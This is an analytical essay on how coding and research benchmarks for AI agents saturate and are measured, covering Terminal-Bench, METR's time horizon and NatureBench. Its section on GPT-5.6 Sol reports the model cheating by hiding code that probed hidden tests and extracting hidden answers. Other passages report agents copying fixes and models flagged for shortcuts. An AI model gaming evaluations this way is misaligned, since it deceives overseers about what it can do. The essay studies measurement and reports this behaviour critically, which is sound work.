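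At first, GPT-5.5 led Datacurve's DeepSWE benchmark with 70%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 with 58%. Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller Google model, scored 5%. By October 2026, Gemini 3.8 Flash, a later model in the same line, scored about 74%, which was only enough for ninth place in LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1*. Datacurve had revised the benchmark by then, so the scores may not be strictly comparable, but the revision is unlikely to explain a rise from 5% to 74%.

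DeepSWE may soon be unable to distinguish the best agents, as happened with the tests it replaced. It has 113 tasks, so a score of 74% has a standard error of about four points, twice as large as it would be on SWE-bench Verified. Datacurve runs each agent four times, but this removes only part of the error. Ranking the best agents with confidence therefore requires large gaps between their scores, and there is less room for such gaps as scores rise.

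Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, made its tasks harder by grading the quality of the code. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* says that more than 20 open-source maintainers helped build the benchmark, with 40 hours of effort per task. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a version in which graders apply a weighted list of criteria to each solution. A solution that fails any criterion marked as a "blocker" scores zero, and other solutions can earn partial credit. This is closer than SWE-bench's grading to how a maintainer decides whether to merge a change.

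The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* gives scores for two Anthropic models on both kinds of test. On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Fable 5 scored 80.3% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.2%. On FrontierCode, they scored 29.3% and 13.4%. The newer model's improvement was modest on Pro, where scores were getting close to the ceiling, but its FrontierCode score was more than double the older model's. These scores don't measure how much better Fable 5 is at programming, but they do show that a clear difference between the models remained.

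FrontierSWE, by the company Proximal, is further from bug fixing than any of these. Prime Intellect's *Launching FrontierSWE on the Environments Hub* reports that agents worked on the first version's tasks for an average of 11 hours each and failed almost all of them. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes the version of September 2026, which has 34 tasks with a limit of 20 hours each. In one, the agent rewrites the version-control program git in the language Zig. In others, it decodes speech from recordings of brain activity or trains a model to forecast the weather. The tasks include scientific computing and AI research, so a benchmark for coding agents may already contain research tasks. Agents can earn partial credit, with each task scored from 0% to 100%. Every model runs in the same harness and attempts each task five times, which can add up to 3,400 hours of agent time per model.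 The leaderboard shows the mean, best and worst scores from the five attempts.

### Terminal-Bench and its moving scale

Terminal-Bench, in which agents complete tasks from a command line, went through four major versions in about sixteen months. According to Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding*, it had 80 tasks in May 2025, 89 in November 2025 and 66 in version 4.0. The leading models scored between 80% and 92% on version 2.1. Version 3.0 followed with 74 harder tasks, because agents had saturated many of the old ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8% on version 2.1 but 34.4% on version 3.0. Claude Opus 5 reached 43.5% within months, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

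Terminal-Bench 4.0 removed the tasks that had become too easy, repaired others and recalculated the time, memory and processing power each task needs. Snorkel AI's ranking, which appears to be for this version, lists GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%, Claude Fable 5.1 at 57.9%, Claude Opus 5 at 53.9% and Claude Fable 5 at 44.5%. Fable 5.1 scored 13 points more than its direct predecessor, Fable 5. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 are effectively tied, because with 66 tasks each score has a standard error of about six points.

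Part of the rise from 34% to 58% came from revising the test. Snorkel AI lists Opus 5 at 42.7% and Fable 5 at 34.1% on version 3.0, so each gained more than ten points on the revised test without any change to the model. Removing easy tasks should have lowered their scores, so the repairs and new resource limits must have raised them by more. This suggests that some failures on version 3.0 were not the agents' fault.

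Anthropic's own figure for Fable 5.1 on version 4.0 was 55.8%, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.1*. That is two points below Snorkel AI's figure, so there is no sign here that the developer inflated its result. The companies disagreed more on version 2.1, for which R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) collects the scores that OpenAI and Anthropic published for the same models:

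| Model | Score published by OpenAI | Score published by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 88.0% | about 81% |
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 84.3% | 88.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 83.4% | 84.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 78.9% | 82.7% |

Each company reports higher scores for its own models than its rival reports for them. In OpenAI's results, GPT-5.5 leads Mythos 5 by almost four points, while in Anthropic's it trails by about seven. This could happen without either company cheating. Anthropic ran all of its tests in a simple harness called mini-SWE-agent, which may suit GPT-5.5 less well than OpenAI's own tools.

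### Harnesses, time limits and refusals

Terminal-Bench's *Harbor-Index* tested how much the harness matters by running models on 82 difficult tasks from 29 benchmarks, both in their makers' own harnesses and in a common one, Terminus-2. GPT-5.5 scored 24.7% in OpenAI's harness and 21.2% in Terminus-2, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 12.2% in Google's and 7.3% in Terminus-2. None of the differences was statistically significant. Which tasks a model solved varied much more between harnesses than its total score did. GPT-5.5 solved 26 tasks in at least one of the two harnesses but only 11 in both, an overlap of 42%. Gemini's overlap was 7%.

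Some of that mismatch is probably luck, because the developers deliberately kept tasks that leading agents solve only occasionally. But one clear cause is that Terminus-2 handles only text. On tasks that involved reading a photograph or a chart, there were 13 cases where only one harness led to a solution, and in 12 of them it was the maker's own.

Time limits had a larger effect. GPT-5.5 and Gemini ran out of time on about 11% of tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 on 32%, and models with freely downloadable weights on 31% to 46%. The developers set the limit for most tasks at 1.2 to 1.5 times what the fastest model needed, so a slower agent could fail a task it would have finished with another hour. They defend this by saying that users want fast solutions. That is reasonable for comparing products, but the scores understate what a slow agent can do. MirrorCode's week-long limit is better for measuring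 that.

VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that when DeepSWE appeared in May 2026, cost, running time and the amount of text produced varied about tenfold between agents, but none of them correlated strongly with the share of tasks solved. This compares different agents, so a given agent may still do better with more time.

Safety restrictions also complicate benchmark scores. Most of the remaining errors in Terminal-Bench 4.0 come from models refusing a task or exceeding their output limit. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) describes two evaluators that accept a replacement model's work when a model refuses a task, so a score listed under one model's name can include work by another. Vals AI gives tasks that Opus 5 refuses to the older Opus 4.8, and publishes one Terminal-Bench 2.1 score that includes the older model's results and another that counts those tasks as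 failures. Artificial Analysis gives a replacement model's solution the same credit as any other in its Coding Agent Index.

Choosing harder tasks also tends to bring in broken ones, since nobody can solve a task whose grading is wrong. Harbor-Index excluded about a third of its hardest candidate tasks because they were broken. In tasks from the GAIA2 benchmark, for example, a simulation never produced the events the agent was supposed to respond to, so every attempt ran out of time.

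### Credit above the pass mark

Dong and colleagues argue that evaluators are often too quick to blame easy tasks for saturation. In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent has to speed up a slow database query. The test times the new query but records only whether it meets a threshold, so an agent that barely passes gets the same score as one whose query runs ten times faster.

Researchers re-scored published results from eight benchmarks to find out how much information is lost, grouping statistically indistinguishable agents into tiers. In September 2024 the top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified formed three tiers. Two years later they formed one, with only 3.6 points between first and tenth place. The tests also contained errors. Stricter tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing solutions, while neighbouring agents were typically less than half a point apart. Correcting for this reduced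 the leading tier from 23 agents to five, but neighbours in the ranking remained tied, so better tests alone will not produce a reliable ranking on this benchmark.

Dong and colleagues' clearest evidence for graded credit comes from ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests that score solutions numerically. Those scores separate the top ten models into three tiers. When they replaced the scores with a pass mark at the median human contestant's level, five models passed 39 of the 40 contests and all ten fell into one tier. Nearly half of all runs had beaten the median contestant, and the pass mark did not record by how much.

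Raising the pass mark did not solve the problem. With the mark set at the contest winner's level, the newest models split into two tiers, but 89% of the models released by the end of 2025 scored zero on every contest. Each pass mark separates models only within a limited range of ability. The experiment supports graded credit, but it does not show that harder benchmarks are futile, because a new benchmark would also add new tasks, which the experiment does not simulate.

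The proposed score starts with a gate G, which is 1 if the solution is valid and 0 if it is not. It then measures some quantity J, such as running time, and compares it with a baseline and with an expert reference solution:

s = G × min(3, max(0, log(J / J_base) / log(J_ref / J_base)))

Suppose the original program takes 100 seconds and the expert's version takes 25. A solution that takes 100 seconds scores 0, one that takes 50 scores 0.5, and one that matches the expert scores 1. Each halving of the time adds half a point, so a solution that takes 12.5 seconds scores 1.5. The maximum score is 3, which a solution would reach at about 1.6 seconds.

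The logarithm follows from two requirements. The score should be the same whether time is measured in seconds or minutes, so it must be a function f of only the ratio x = J / J_base. Two successive improvements should also earn the sum of their separate credits, so f(xy) = f(x) + f(y). The only continuous functions that meet both requirements are multiples of log x. The second requirement is debatable, because someone who waits ten hours for a result may care far more about the first halving than the fifth. The limit of 3 is a convention that stops one task from dominating the average. Without it, a single task that the expert had barely improved would have contributed a third of the total score on SWE-fficiency, a benchmark for making code faster.

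Five of the eight benchmarks had the detailed results needed to test the idea:

| Benchmark | Runs that beat the reference | Tiers in the top ten, pass/fail | Tiers in the top ten, graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 47.8% | 1 | 3 |
| AlgoTune (faster numerical code) | 70.6% | 2 | 3 |
| SWE-fficiency (faster code in real projects; seven models) | 36.3% | 4 | 4 |
| MLE-bench (machine-learning competitions) | 10.8% | 4 | 3 |
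| METR's tasks | 3.7% | 3 | not available |

Graded credit clearly restored the differences between agents on ALE-Bench and helped a little on AlgoTune. It made the differences less clear on MLE-bench, where pass/fail grading still separated the agents. Dong and colleagues conclude that graded credit helps mainly when many agents already beat the reference, a narrower claim than their paper's title suggests. The comparison of pass marks uses only ALE-Bench, where many of the models' release dates are reconstructed.

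They then ran four models on 13 Terminal-Bench tasks that measure such a quantity, with three attempts per task. Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied under pass/fail grading. On one task, all of their attempts passed, but Opus 5's median speed-up was 10.9-fold, compared with 1.3-fold for the other two. Across all 13 tasks, the graded score separated only one of the tied pairs, Opus 5 and Gemini, and that difference disappeared when failed attempts were excluded. The results show large differences on particular tasks but give little evidence about which of the three is better overall.

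The more serious limit for most coding tests is that they have no quantity to score by degree, because a bug is usually either fixed or not. Only 18 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 compare a quantity with a threshold, and none of the 30 tasks that Dong and colleagues sampled from SWE-bench Verified does. FrontierCode's weighted criteria allow partial credit for bug fixes and similar work, but they depend on judgements about code quality that are harder to check than a running time.

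When agents have the same pass rate, evaluators can still compare which tasks they solve and how much they cost. On a benchmark run by Snorkel AI (2026), Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each solved 33 tasks to the required standard. Only 13 tasks were solved by all three, but 55 were solved by at least one, so a team using all three could solve far more tasks than a team using one. The cost of the text they produced ranged from $0.99 for GPT-5.6 Sol to $2.98 for Fable 5. Dong and colleagues found that tied agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0 had median costs of $0.44 to $2.47 per attempt. Newer models are not consistently cheaper. On MirrorCode, Opus 4.7 cost a third as much as Opus 4.1 for the same tasks, but GPT-5.5 cost three times as much as GPT-5.

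## METR's time horizon: task length as the measure

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) proposed tracking progress across very different benchmarks by the time a skilled person needs for each task. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. This measure can keep rising as long as someone can supply longer tasks. METR, the organisation behind the paper, began to run short of them in early 2026 and added longer ones in November.

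A five-hour horizon refers to how long a person would take to do the task, not how long an agent works unaided. An agent may finish in far less time, as Opus 4.7 did with gotree.

### From timed people to a fitted curve

METR needed tasks of very different lengths, but no existing benchmark was both easy enough for GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely write a coherent paragraph, and hard enough for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in 2025. METR therefore combined three sets of tasks, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains. The shortest tasks are 66 single steps from a developer's work, each taking a person between 1 and 30 seconds. At the other end, RE-Bench consists of machine-learning problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. A larger collection called HCAST covers much of the range between them. The combined set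 has 170 tasks.

METR then timed people with relevant expertise on the tasks. It defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which gives one very slow person less influence than an ordinary average would. It estimated the length of tasks that nobody had completed under timed conditions. Each agent attempted the same tasks several times, and a program marked every attempt as a pass or a fail.

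The last step is to fit a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to each agent's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the agent's horizon, and β is the slope, which determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The fitting procedure looks for the values of h and β that make the agent's actual record of passes and fails most probable. Tasks of every length influence the answer, including those far from the horizon. The horizon at any other success rate q follows from the same two numbers:

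h_q = h × 2^(−ln(q / (1 − q)) / β)

To estimate the uncertainty, METR draws many random samples from its tasks and attempts, refits the curve each time and reports the range that contains 95% of the resulting horizons. To measure the trend, it plots the logarithm of the horizon against each leading model's release date. A straight line on that plot means the horizon doubles at regular intervals, and the slope gives the doubling time.

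The method makes sense only if the time a task takes people is a good guide to how hard it is for models. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a summary of the paper, reports that it is. The models of the time succeeded at almost all short tasks and much less often at long ones. METR attributes this to agents struggling to string many steps together, even though they usually have the skills for each step.

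The curve also shows how steady progress can look like a plateau on a test of short tasks. Suppose that every task on a benchmark takes a person half an hour, and that the curve has a slope of 0.5 for every agent. An agent with a horizon of one hour will score 62%, and agents with horizons of 4, 16 and 64 hours will score 82%, 92% and 97%. Each fourfold increase in the horizon raises the score by less than the one before. Most tasks on SWE-bench Verified would take a developer less than an hour, so its scores would probably bunch in this way even if grading were perfect.

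### Claude Opus 4.5 as a worked example

METR tested Claude Opus 4.5 on the original tasks and found a horizon of 289 minutes at a 50% success rate and 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Going from 27 to 289 minutes takes log₂(289/27) ≈ 3.4 doublings, over which the log-odds of success fall from ln 4 ≈ 1.39 to zero. The slope of the curve is therefore 1.39/3.4, or about 0.4 per doubling, which means each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by a third. On this curve, Opus 4.5 has a 71% chance of completing a one-hour task, 43% for an eight-hour task and 28% for a 24-hour task.

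A LessWrong comment by tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's figures for GPT-5, released in August 2025, on the same tasks as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. These imply a steeper slope of about 0.56. Between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon more than doubled while the 80% horizon rose by two minutes. In late 2025, someone could therefore argue that agents were improving quickly or that they had stalled, depending on which success rate they quoted.

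The stall in the 80% horizon was brief. A commenter replying to tdo treated the 25 minutes as strong evidence against the *AI 2027* scenario, whose fastest line reached an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. That date was only slightly too early, since Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the 80% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at four hours in early 2026.

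Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of the field, argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% is a low bar and that a graph based on it doesn't measure reliable performance. He is right about what the number means, and few employers would accept a 50% success rate. But reliability on tasks of a given length improved too. From Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview, the 80% horizon grew about ninefold, while the 50% horizon grew a little over threefold, from under 5 hours to about 16. METR changed some of its tasks in between, and 16 hours was close to the most it could measure, so the difference in growth may be smaller than it looks.

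Marcus would also like to see horizons at 95% or 99%. For Opus 4.5, the fitted curve implies about two minutes at 95% and seven seconds at 99%. Those values are nearly meaningless, because they depend on the shape of the curve at its far end and on a handful of failures at very short tasks. If noise capped success rates at 98%, a 99% horizon would also be impossible to reach.

### Running out of hard tasks

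METR's estimates for leading models show the growth that made the chart famous. Lee gives all but the last of these, which is the figure that Marcus discusses:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
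| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | about 16 hours |

The horizon doubled about every six months from GPT-4 to o1, and about every three and a half months from o1 to Opus 4.6. Each rate is a crude estimate based on only two models, but the whole series also shows growth speeding up. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's January 2026 figures, estimates that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months, compared with threefold a year before 2024.

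The post also predicts that the pace will drop in 2026 or 2027. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is trained to repeat what succeeds, used little computing power at first, so developers could increase that amount very quickly. Once it takes up a sizeable share of total computing power, it can grow only about as fast as the total does. This reasoning gives grounds to expect a slowdown but does not show that one has begun.

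The January figures came from a revised suite, Time Horizon 1.1. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the original tasks had taken people eight hours or less, which left few that were too hard for the newest models. For Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval was more than 20 hours, over four times the estimate. According to METR's post on the revision (2026), the new suite had 228 tasks, including 31 that take at least eight hours, up from 14, and this narrowed the intervals for recent models.

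When METR revised its tasks, GPT-5's time horizon rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to about three hours, though the model had not changed. Opus 4.5's horizon rose only slightly, from 4 hours 49 minutes to 4 hours 53 minutes. METR attributes such shifts mainly to the different tasks and to random variation between runs.

The extra tasks were sufficient for only a few weeks. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, Lee reports, because the model solved some of the hardest problems in the suite. Estimating the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time requires tasks both shorter and longer than that length. If the agent passes most of the longest tasks, many curves fit the results almost equally well, and some cross 50% at lengths far beyond METR's longest task. The range from 5 to 66 hours spans 3.7 doublings, or 15 months of progress at one doubling every four months, so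 the estimate for Opus 4.6 alone cannot show whether progress had sped up, slowed down or stayed on trend. METR's David Rein told people celebrating the result that "extremely noisy" was meant literally.

Mythos Preview then reached about 16 hours, the level above which METR considers its estimates unreliable on these tasks. Marcus replies that the suite still had plenty of room at 80%, and it did, since the 80% horizon was four hours. But METR doesn't have enough longer tasks to keep measuring that horizon for more than a few doublings. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR staff member doubted that colleagues could write enough new software tasks of the same kind to measure agents' true horizons through the end of 2026. By then, agents had built a web browser and a C compiler to detailed specifications, which would take people weeks or months, and had done it better than their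 measured horizons suggested.

### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

The difficulty with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR tested before its release in June 2026, was deciding what counts as a success, because the model cheated. METR's summary of the evaluation (2026) gives two examples. On one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained concealed code that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated in the same simple harness.

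The horizon depends on how one scores those attempts. Notes from the Circus' *The Automated Understudy* lists the results:

- 11.3 hours if they count as failures
- about 71 hours if METR leaves them out
- more than 270 hours if they count as successes

The highest value is 24 times the lowest, a gap equal to about a year and a half of progress at a four-month doubling time. At the lowest value, Sol was no better than Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The middle value puts Sol two and a half doublings ahead. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

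Counting an answer obtained by cheating as a success overstates what the model can do. Excluding those attempts probably overstates it too, because cheating is most useful on tasks that the agent can't otherwise solve, so the excluded attempts are likely failures. Counting them as failures gives the most cautious estimate, 11.3 hours. The true figure could be well above that if the model could have solved some of the tasks without cheating. METR adds that the prompts in its harness may affect how often a model cheats.

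Agents had similarly copied fixes on SWE-bench Pro, but testers could block internet access and rerun that benchmark. To block exploits on METR's suite, they would have to find each weakness in more than 200 separately built tasks, and models are getting better at finding those weaknesses first. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that every model it had tested for cheating had tried to cheat.

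### The update of November 2026

METR published a larger revision on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated publicly available models on abilities that matter for automating AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR added to the old suite tasks that would take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended.

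On verifiable tasks, whose results a program can check, capabilities kept growing exponentially. The earlier chart had shown horizons doubling every four months, or growing eightfold a year, a little below the tenfold rate that *METR Time Horizons* had calculated in January. The intervals are too wide for the difference between those rates to matter. Lengthening the tasks did not reveal a plateau, though the new tasks could have exposed a limit beyond the reach of the old suite.

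The longer tasks introduce a new weakness. METR estimated how long people would need for them, since timing people is often impractical. Having three people each spend four weeks on one task would take 480 working hours for a single point on the chart, whereas Bloom and colleagues used about 2,500 hours for their whole study. Estimates for long projects can be very rough. Epoch AI's range for gotree spans a factor of 8.5, or about a year of progress at a four-month doubling time. METR therefore has stronger evidence that horizons are still growing than it has for the length of the latest one. METR has also tried measuring in dollars instead of hours, and The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes this measure, the expenditure horizon.

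### Tasks that need judgement

The more open-ended tasks test whether progress on checkable work carries over to other work. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that it does. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can immediately check whether the model succeeded. Choosing a research direction provides no such immediate feedback, because success is hard to define and may take months to show.

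In one of METR's judgement tasks, models had to design a new evaluation for AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Even so, the models improved at designing evaluations. METR rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and those of a year earlier "clearly below" it. The bar must be lower than producing something METR would use, since even the newer models did not do that. A pass-or-fail test of usefulness would have given zero in both years and would not have shown the improvement, as happened with pass marks on ALE-Bench.

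Nobody can yet say how fast this improvement is going. Ratings such as "clearly below" and "borderline above" rank the models but don't show how far apart they are, and there is no list of human working times for converting the ratings into hours. Expert opinion is also noisy. People are unlikely to agree more closely on what makes a good evaluation or argument than the maintainers in METR's patch study did on what was ready to merge. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

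Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised AI evaluations, welcomed the more creative tasks and was not surprised that models fell short on them. The results support only a limited conclusion, because two kinds of task cannot represent judgement in general, and many human researchers might also fail to design an evaluation that satisfies METR's staff. But if agents had acquired good research judgement as a by-product of training on code, they would probably have produced at least one useful design.

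### Witkin's objections

Nathan Witkin thinks the chart was never good evidence. In *Against the METR graph*, an edited version of which appeared in the AI publication Transformer, he argues that it reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. He objects mainly to the tasks and to the people who supplied the human times.

Witkin can quote METR's own paper on the limitations of its tasks, and he credits the paper for its candour. Bloom and colleagues list systematic differences between their tasks and ordinary work. A program must be able to score every task, which rules out many that call for value judgements. The agent never has to coordinate or compete with others. It seldom has to economise on a scarce resource, and few tasks carry a severe penalty for a mistake. All of these differences probably make the tasks easier for an agent than a real job of the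 same length.

METR tried to find out how much this matters. Bloom and colleagues rated their longer tasks for "messiness", using features such as unclear instructions or a changing environment. Models did worse on the messier tasks than on others of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both, with no sign of a plateau specific to the messier ones. This is reasonable evidence about the trend, though even METR's messiest tasks were scored automatically and were tidy compared with office work. The judgement tasks of November 2026 go further, and METR did find a gap on those. Records from inside the laboratories also suggest one. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents succeed at 46% of in-house research tasks lasting two to four hours.

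Witkin objects that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people, drawn from its own peers. A small sample makes each task's length uncertain, and an unrepresentative one can shift all the lengths in the same direction. METR accepts part of this criticism. Its times are those of a generally skilled programmer who is new to the project, and Naam notes that someone who already knows the field might be as much as ten times faster. METR also counts only successful attempts, which biases the results toward shorter times, because slower people may give up on hard tasks and only the unusually quick ones are recorded.

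These errors affect the level of the horizon much more than its growth. If the right specialist would be ten times faster on every task, Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 12 hours to 72 minutes and GPT-4's from 4 minutes to 24 seconds, but the doubling time stays the same. The growth rate changes only if the error depends on task length. If METR overstates the length of long tasks more than short ones, so that a measured doubling is really a 74% increase (0.8 of a doubling), a four-month doubling time becomes five months. The true trend would be a plateau only if METR overstated long tasks by a factor that grows almost as fast as the measured horizon.

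Witkin's criticism therefore weakens the hour figures more than the trend. Neither the sample nor the tasks justifies reading "12 hours" as the length of job that a company could hand over to an agent. But there is good evidence that agents in 2026 complete much longer self-contained programming tasks than agents in 2024 did. MirrorCode, which used different programs and a different grading method, supports the same conclusion.

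### The trend in the Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI offers a comparison that doesn't depend on timing people. The best public score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. OpenAI's own version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. The two figures cover different periods, so the higher one doesn't show that progress has sped up, but neither is evidence that it has stopped.

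Naam reports a rule of thumb that, among the models METR has tested, the 80% horizon doubles with about every five-point increase in ECI. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every 4.3 months, and at OpenAI's 16.4 points a year, about every 3.7 months. Both are close to METR's own doubling time.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the five points come from the same models and horizons that the conversion is meant to check. It does show that the two measures moved together while METR could still measure both ends of the range. They can diverge for a single model. Mythos Preview alarmed many people when it reached the top of METR's suite, but Marcus notes that it was not far off the ECI trend. That fits the view that the suite exaggerated the jump because it had few tasks left at that level.

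Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up in recent years on three metrics. All three are concentrated in programming and mathematics, which developers have deliberately targeted and where answers are easy to check. Epoch AI warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have accelerated similarly. It found no comparable acceleration on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning test in which models have no external tools, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models and could easily have missed one. Lewis's doubts about units apply to all these results, since a different scale could change the shape of any of the curves.

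An overall score can also rise when mathematics improves and coding does not, so the separate scores matter here. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, breaks the index down for the leading models of autumn 2026. GPT-6 Astra has the highest overall score, at 166, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. Astra scores 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 leads with 167, so Astra's overall record is not a coding record.

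Forecasters have started to use such indices to extend METR's chart beyond the range of the old suite. Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal version, AECI, to estimate that the best available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) covers METR's investigation of Anthropic, which examined the same index.) Todd's estimate assumes that a relationship observed on tasks of up to about 16 hours holds for longer ones, and there are no timed human attempts to check it against. Naam objects that the estimate also describes only benchmark tasks, and that records of actual work at OpenAI and Google imply 80% horizons of minutes.

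## The move to scientific tasks, and tests built from published papers

METR's update included only two judgement tasks. Other groups have built larger tests of scientific work, often from a published study that they hide from the agent. Laboratories and evaluators seem to be adding such tests to their coding benchmarks, and have replaced the failed tests mostly with other coding tests.

### Coding tests at model launches

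OpenAI was still reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in 2025. It has since dropped that test and SWE-bench Pro but still publishes coding scores, using its own Expert-SWE for GPT-5.5 and Terminal-Bench 2.1 for the GPT-5.6 models. According to R&D World, the Terminal-Bench scores ranged from 82.5% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 91.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol running in a mode where several agents share the work.

OpenAI gave coding less prominence when it launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The opening of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* includes three scores, for research mathematics, unfamiliar game-like puzzles and exploiting security flaws, but none for ordinary software engineering. In a later section on coding, OpenAI calls Astra its best model yet for software engineering. The next section covers scientific discovery.

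Anthropic published a Terminal-Bench 4.0 score for Claude Fable 5.1, but R&D World's headline about the launch was that the model had doubled a score on a science benchmark. Both companies now use science tests as well as coding tests. These launches don't show whether Google does the same.

Independent evaluators have kept their coding tests too. Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE but still ranks the newest models on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Its *All evaluations* puts Kimi K3.1 Pro first with 67.2%, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 65.2% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with 64.1%. Snorkel AI's leaderboard for the science benchmark *Terminal-Bench-Science* appears beside seven coding leaderboards whose top scores range from 16.6% to 64.8%. A shortage of hard coding tasks therefore does not explain why evaluators turned to science.

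### Beating a paper without reading it

Agents got more help in earlier tests of AI research. In PaperBench (2025), they had to replicate 20 machine-learning papers that they could read. MLE-bench used 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a data-science site, and was not based on published science. In the newer tests, the agent gets a study's question and data but not the paper, and has to work out how to reach the result.

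*NatureBench* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) has 90 such tasks. The researchers searched about 5,500 articles from ten Nature-family journals for papers that claim the best result so far on a numerical measure, use public data and solve a problem suited to machine learning. About 200 passed, and later checks removed more than half of those. The tasks cover six areas, including protein biology and molecular design. Each agent has four hours, usually one graphics processor and no web search. It can submit solutions repeatedly and see its score each time.

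To compare tasks with different measures, Wang and colleagues calculate a relative gap between the agent's result m and the published result m_p:

g = d × (m − m_p) / |m_p|

Here d is +1 if higher values are better and −1 if lower values are better. The agent matches the paper if g is at least 0 and surpasses it if g is greater than 0.1. If a paper reports 80% accuracy, an agent needs at least 80% to match it and more than 88% to surpass it.

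The second criterion depends on how the paper reports its result. If a paper reports 95% accuracy, even a perfect agent reaches only g = 0.053, which is too low to count as surpassing the paper. If the same paper had reported a 5% error rate, an agent that cut the error to 4% would reach g = 0.2. The match rate doesn't have this problem, because the better result is the same under either measure.

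| Model | Matches the paper | Surpasses the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.8% | 17.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44.4% | 14.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 41.1% | 15.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 37.8% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.7% | 12.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 (lowest of twelve) | 13.3% | 1.1% |

With 90 tasks, Opus 4.7's surpass rate has a standard error of about four points, so the top four models are too close to rank by that measure. Opus 4.7's median gap was −0.007, so on half of the tasks it came within 1% of the published figure or beat it.

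After each run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 checks for shortcuts such as fabricated outputs, answers recovered from the data or exploitation of the score feedback. A run that fails this check gets no score. The judge rejected 13 of GPT-5.5's runs and none by the two Claude Opus models. Opus 4.7 matched 43 papers and GPT-5.5 matched 40, so GPT-5.5 would rank first if four of its rejected runs were legitimate and matched their papers. The rejections may well be right, since METR also caught a later OpenAI model cheating often, but a second judge from another company would make them more convincing.

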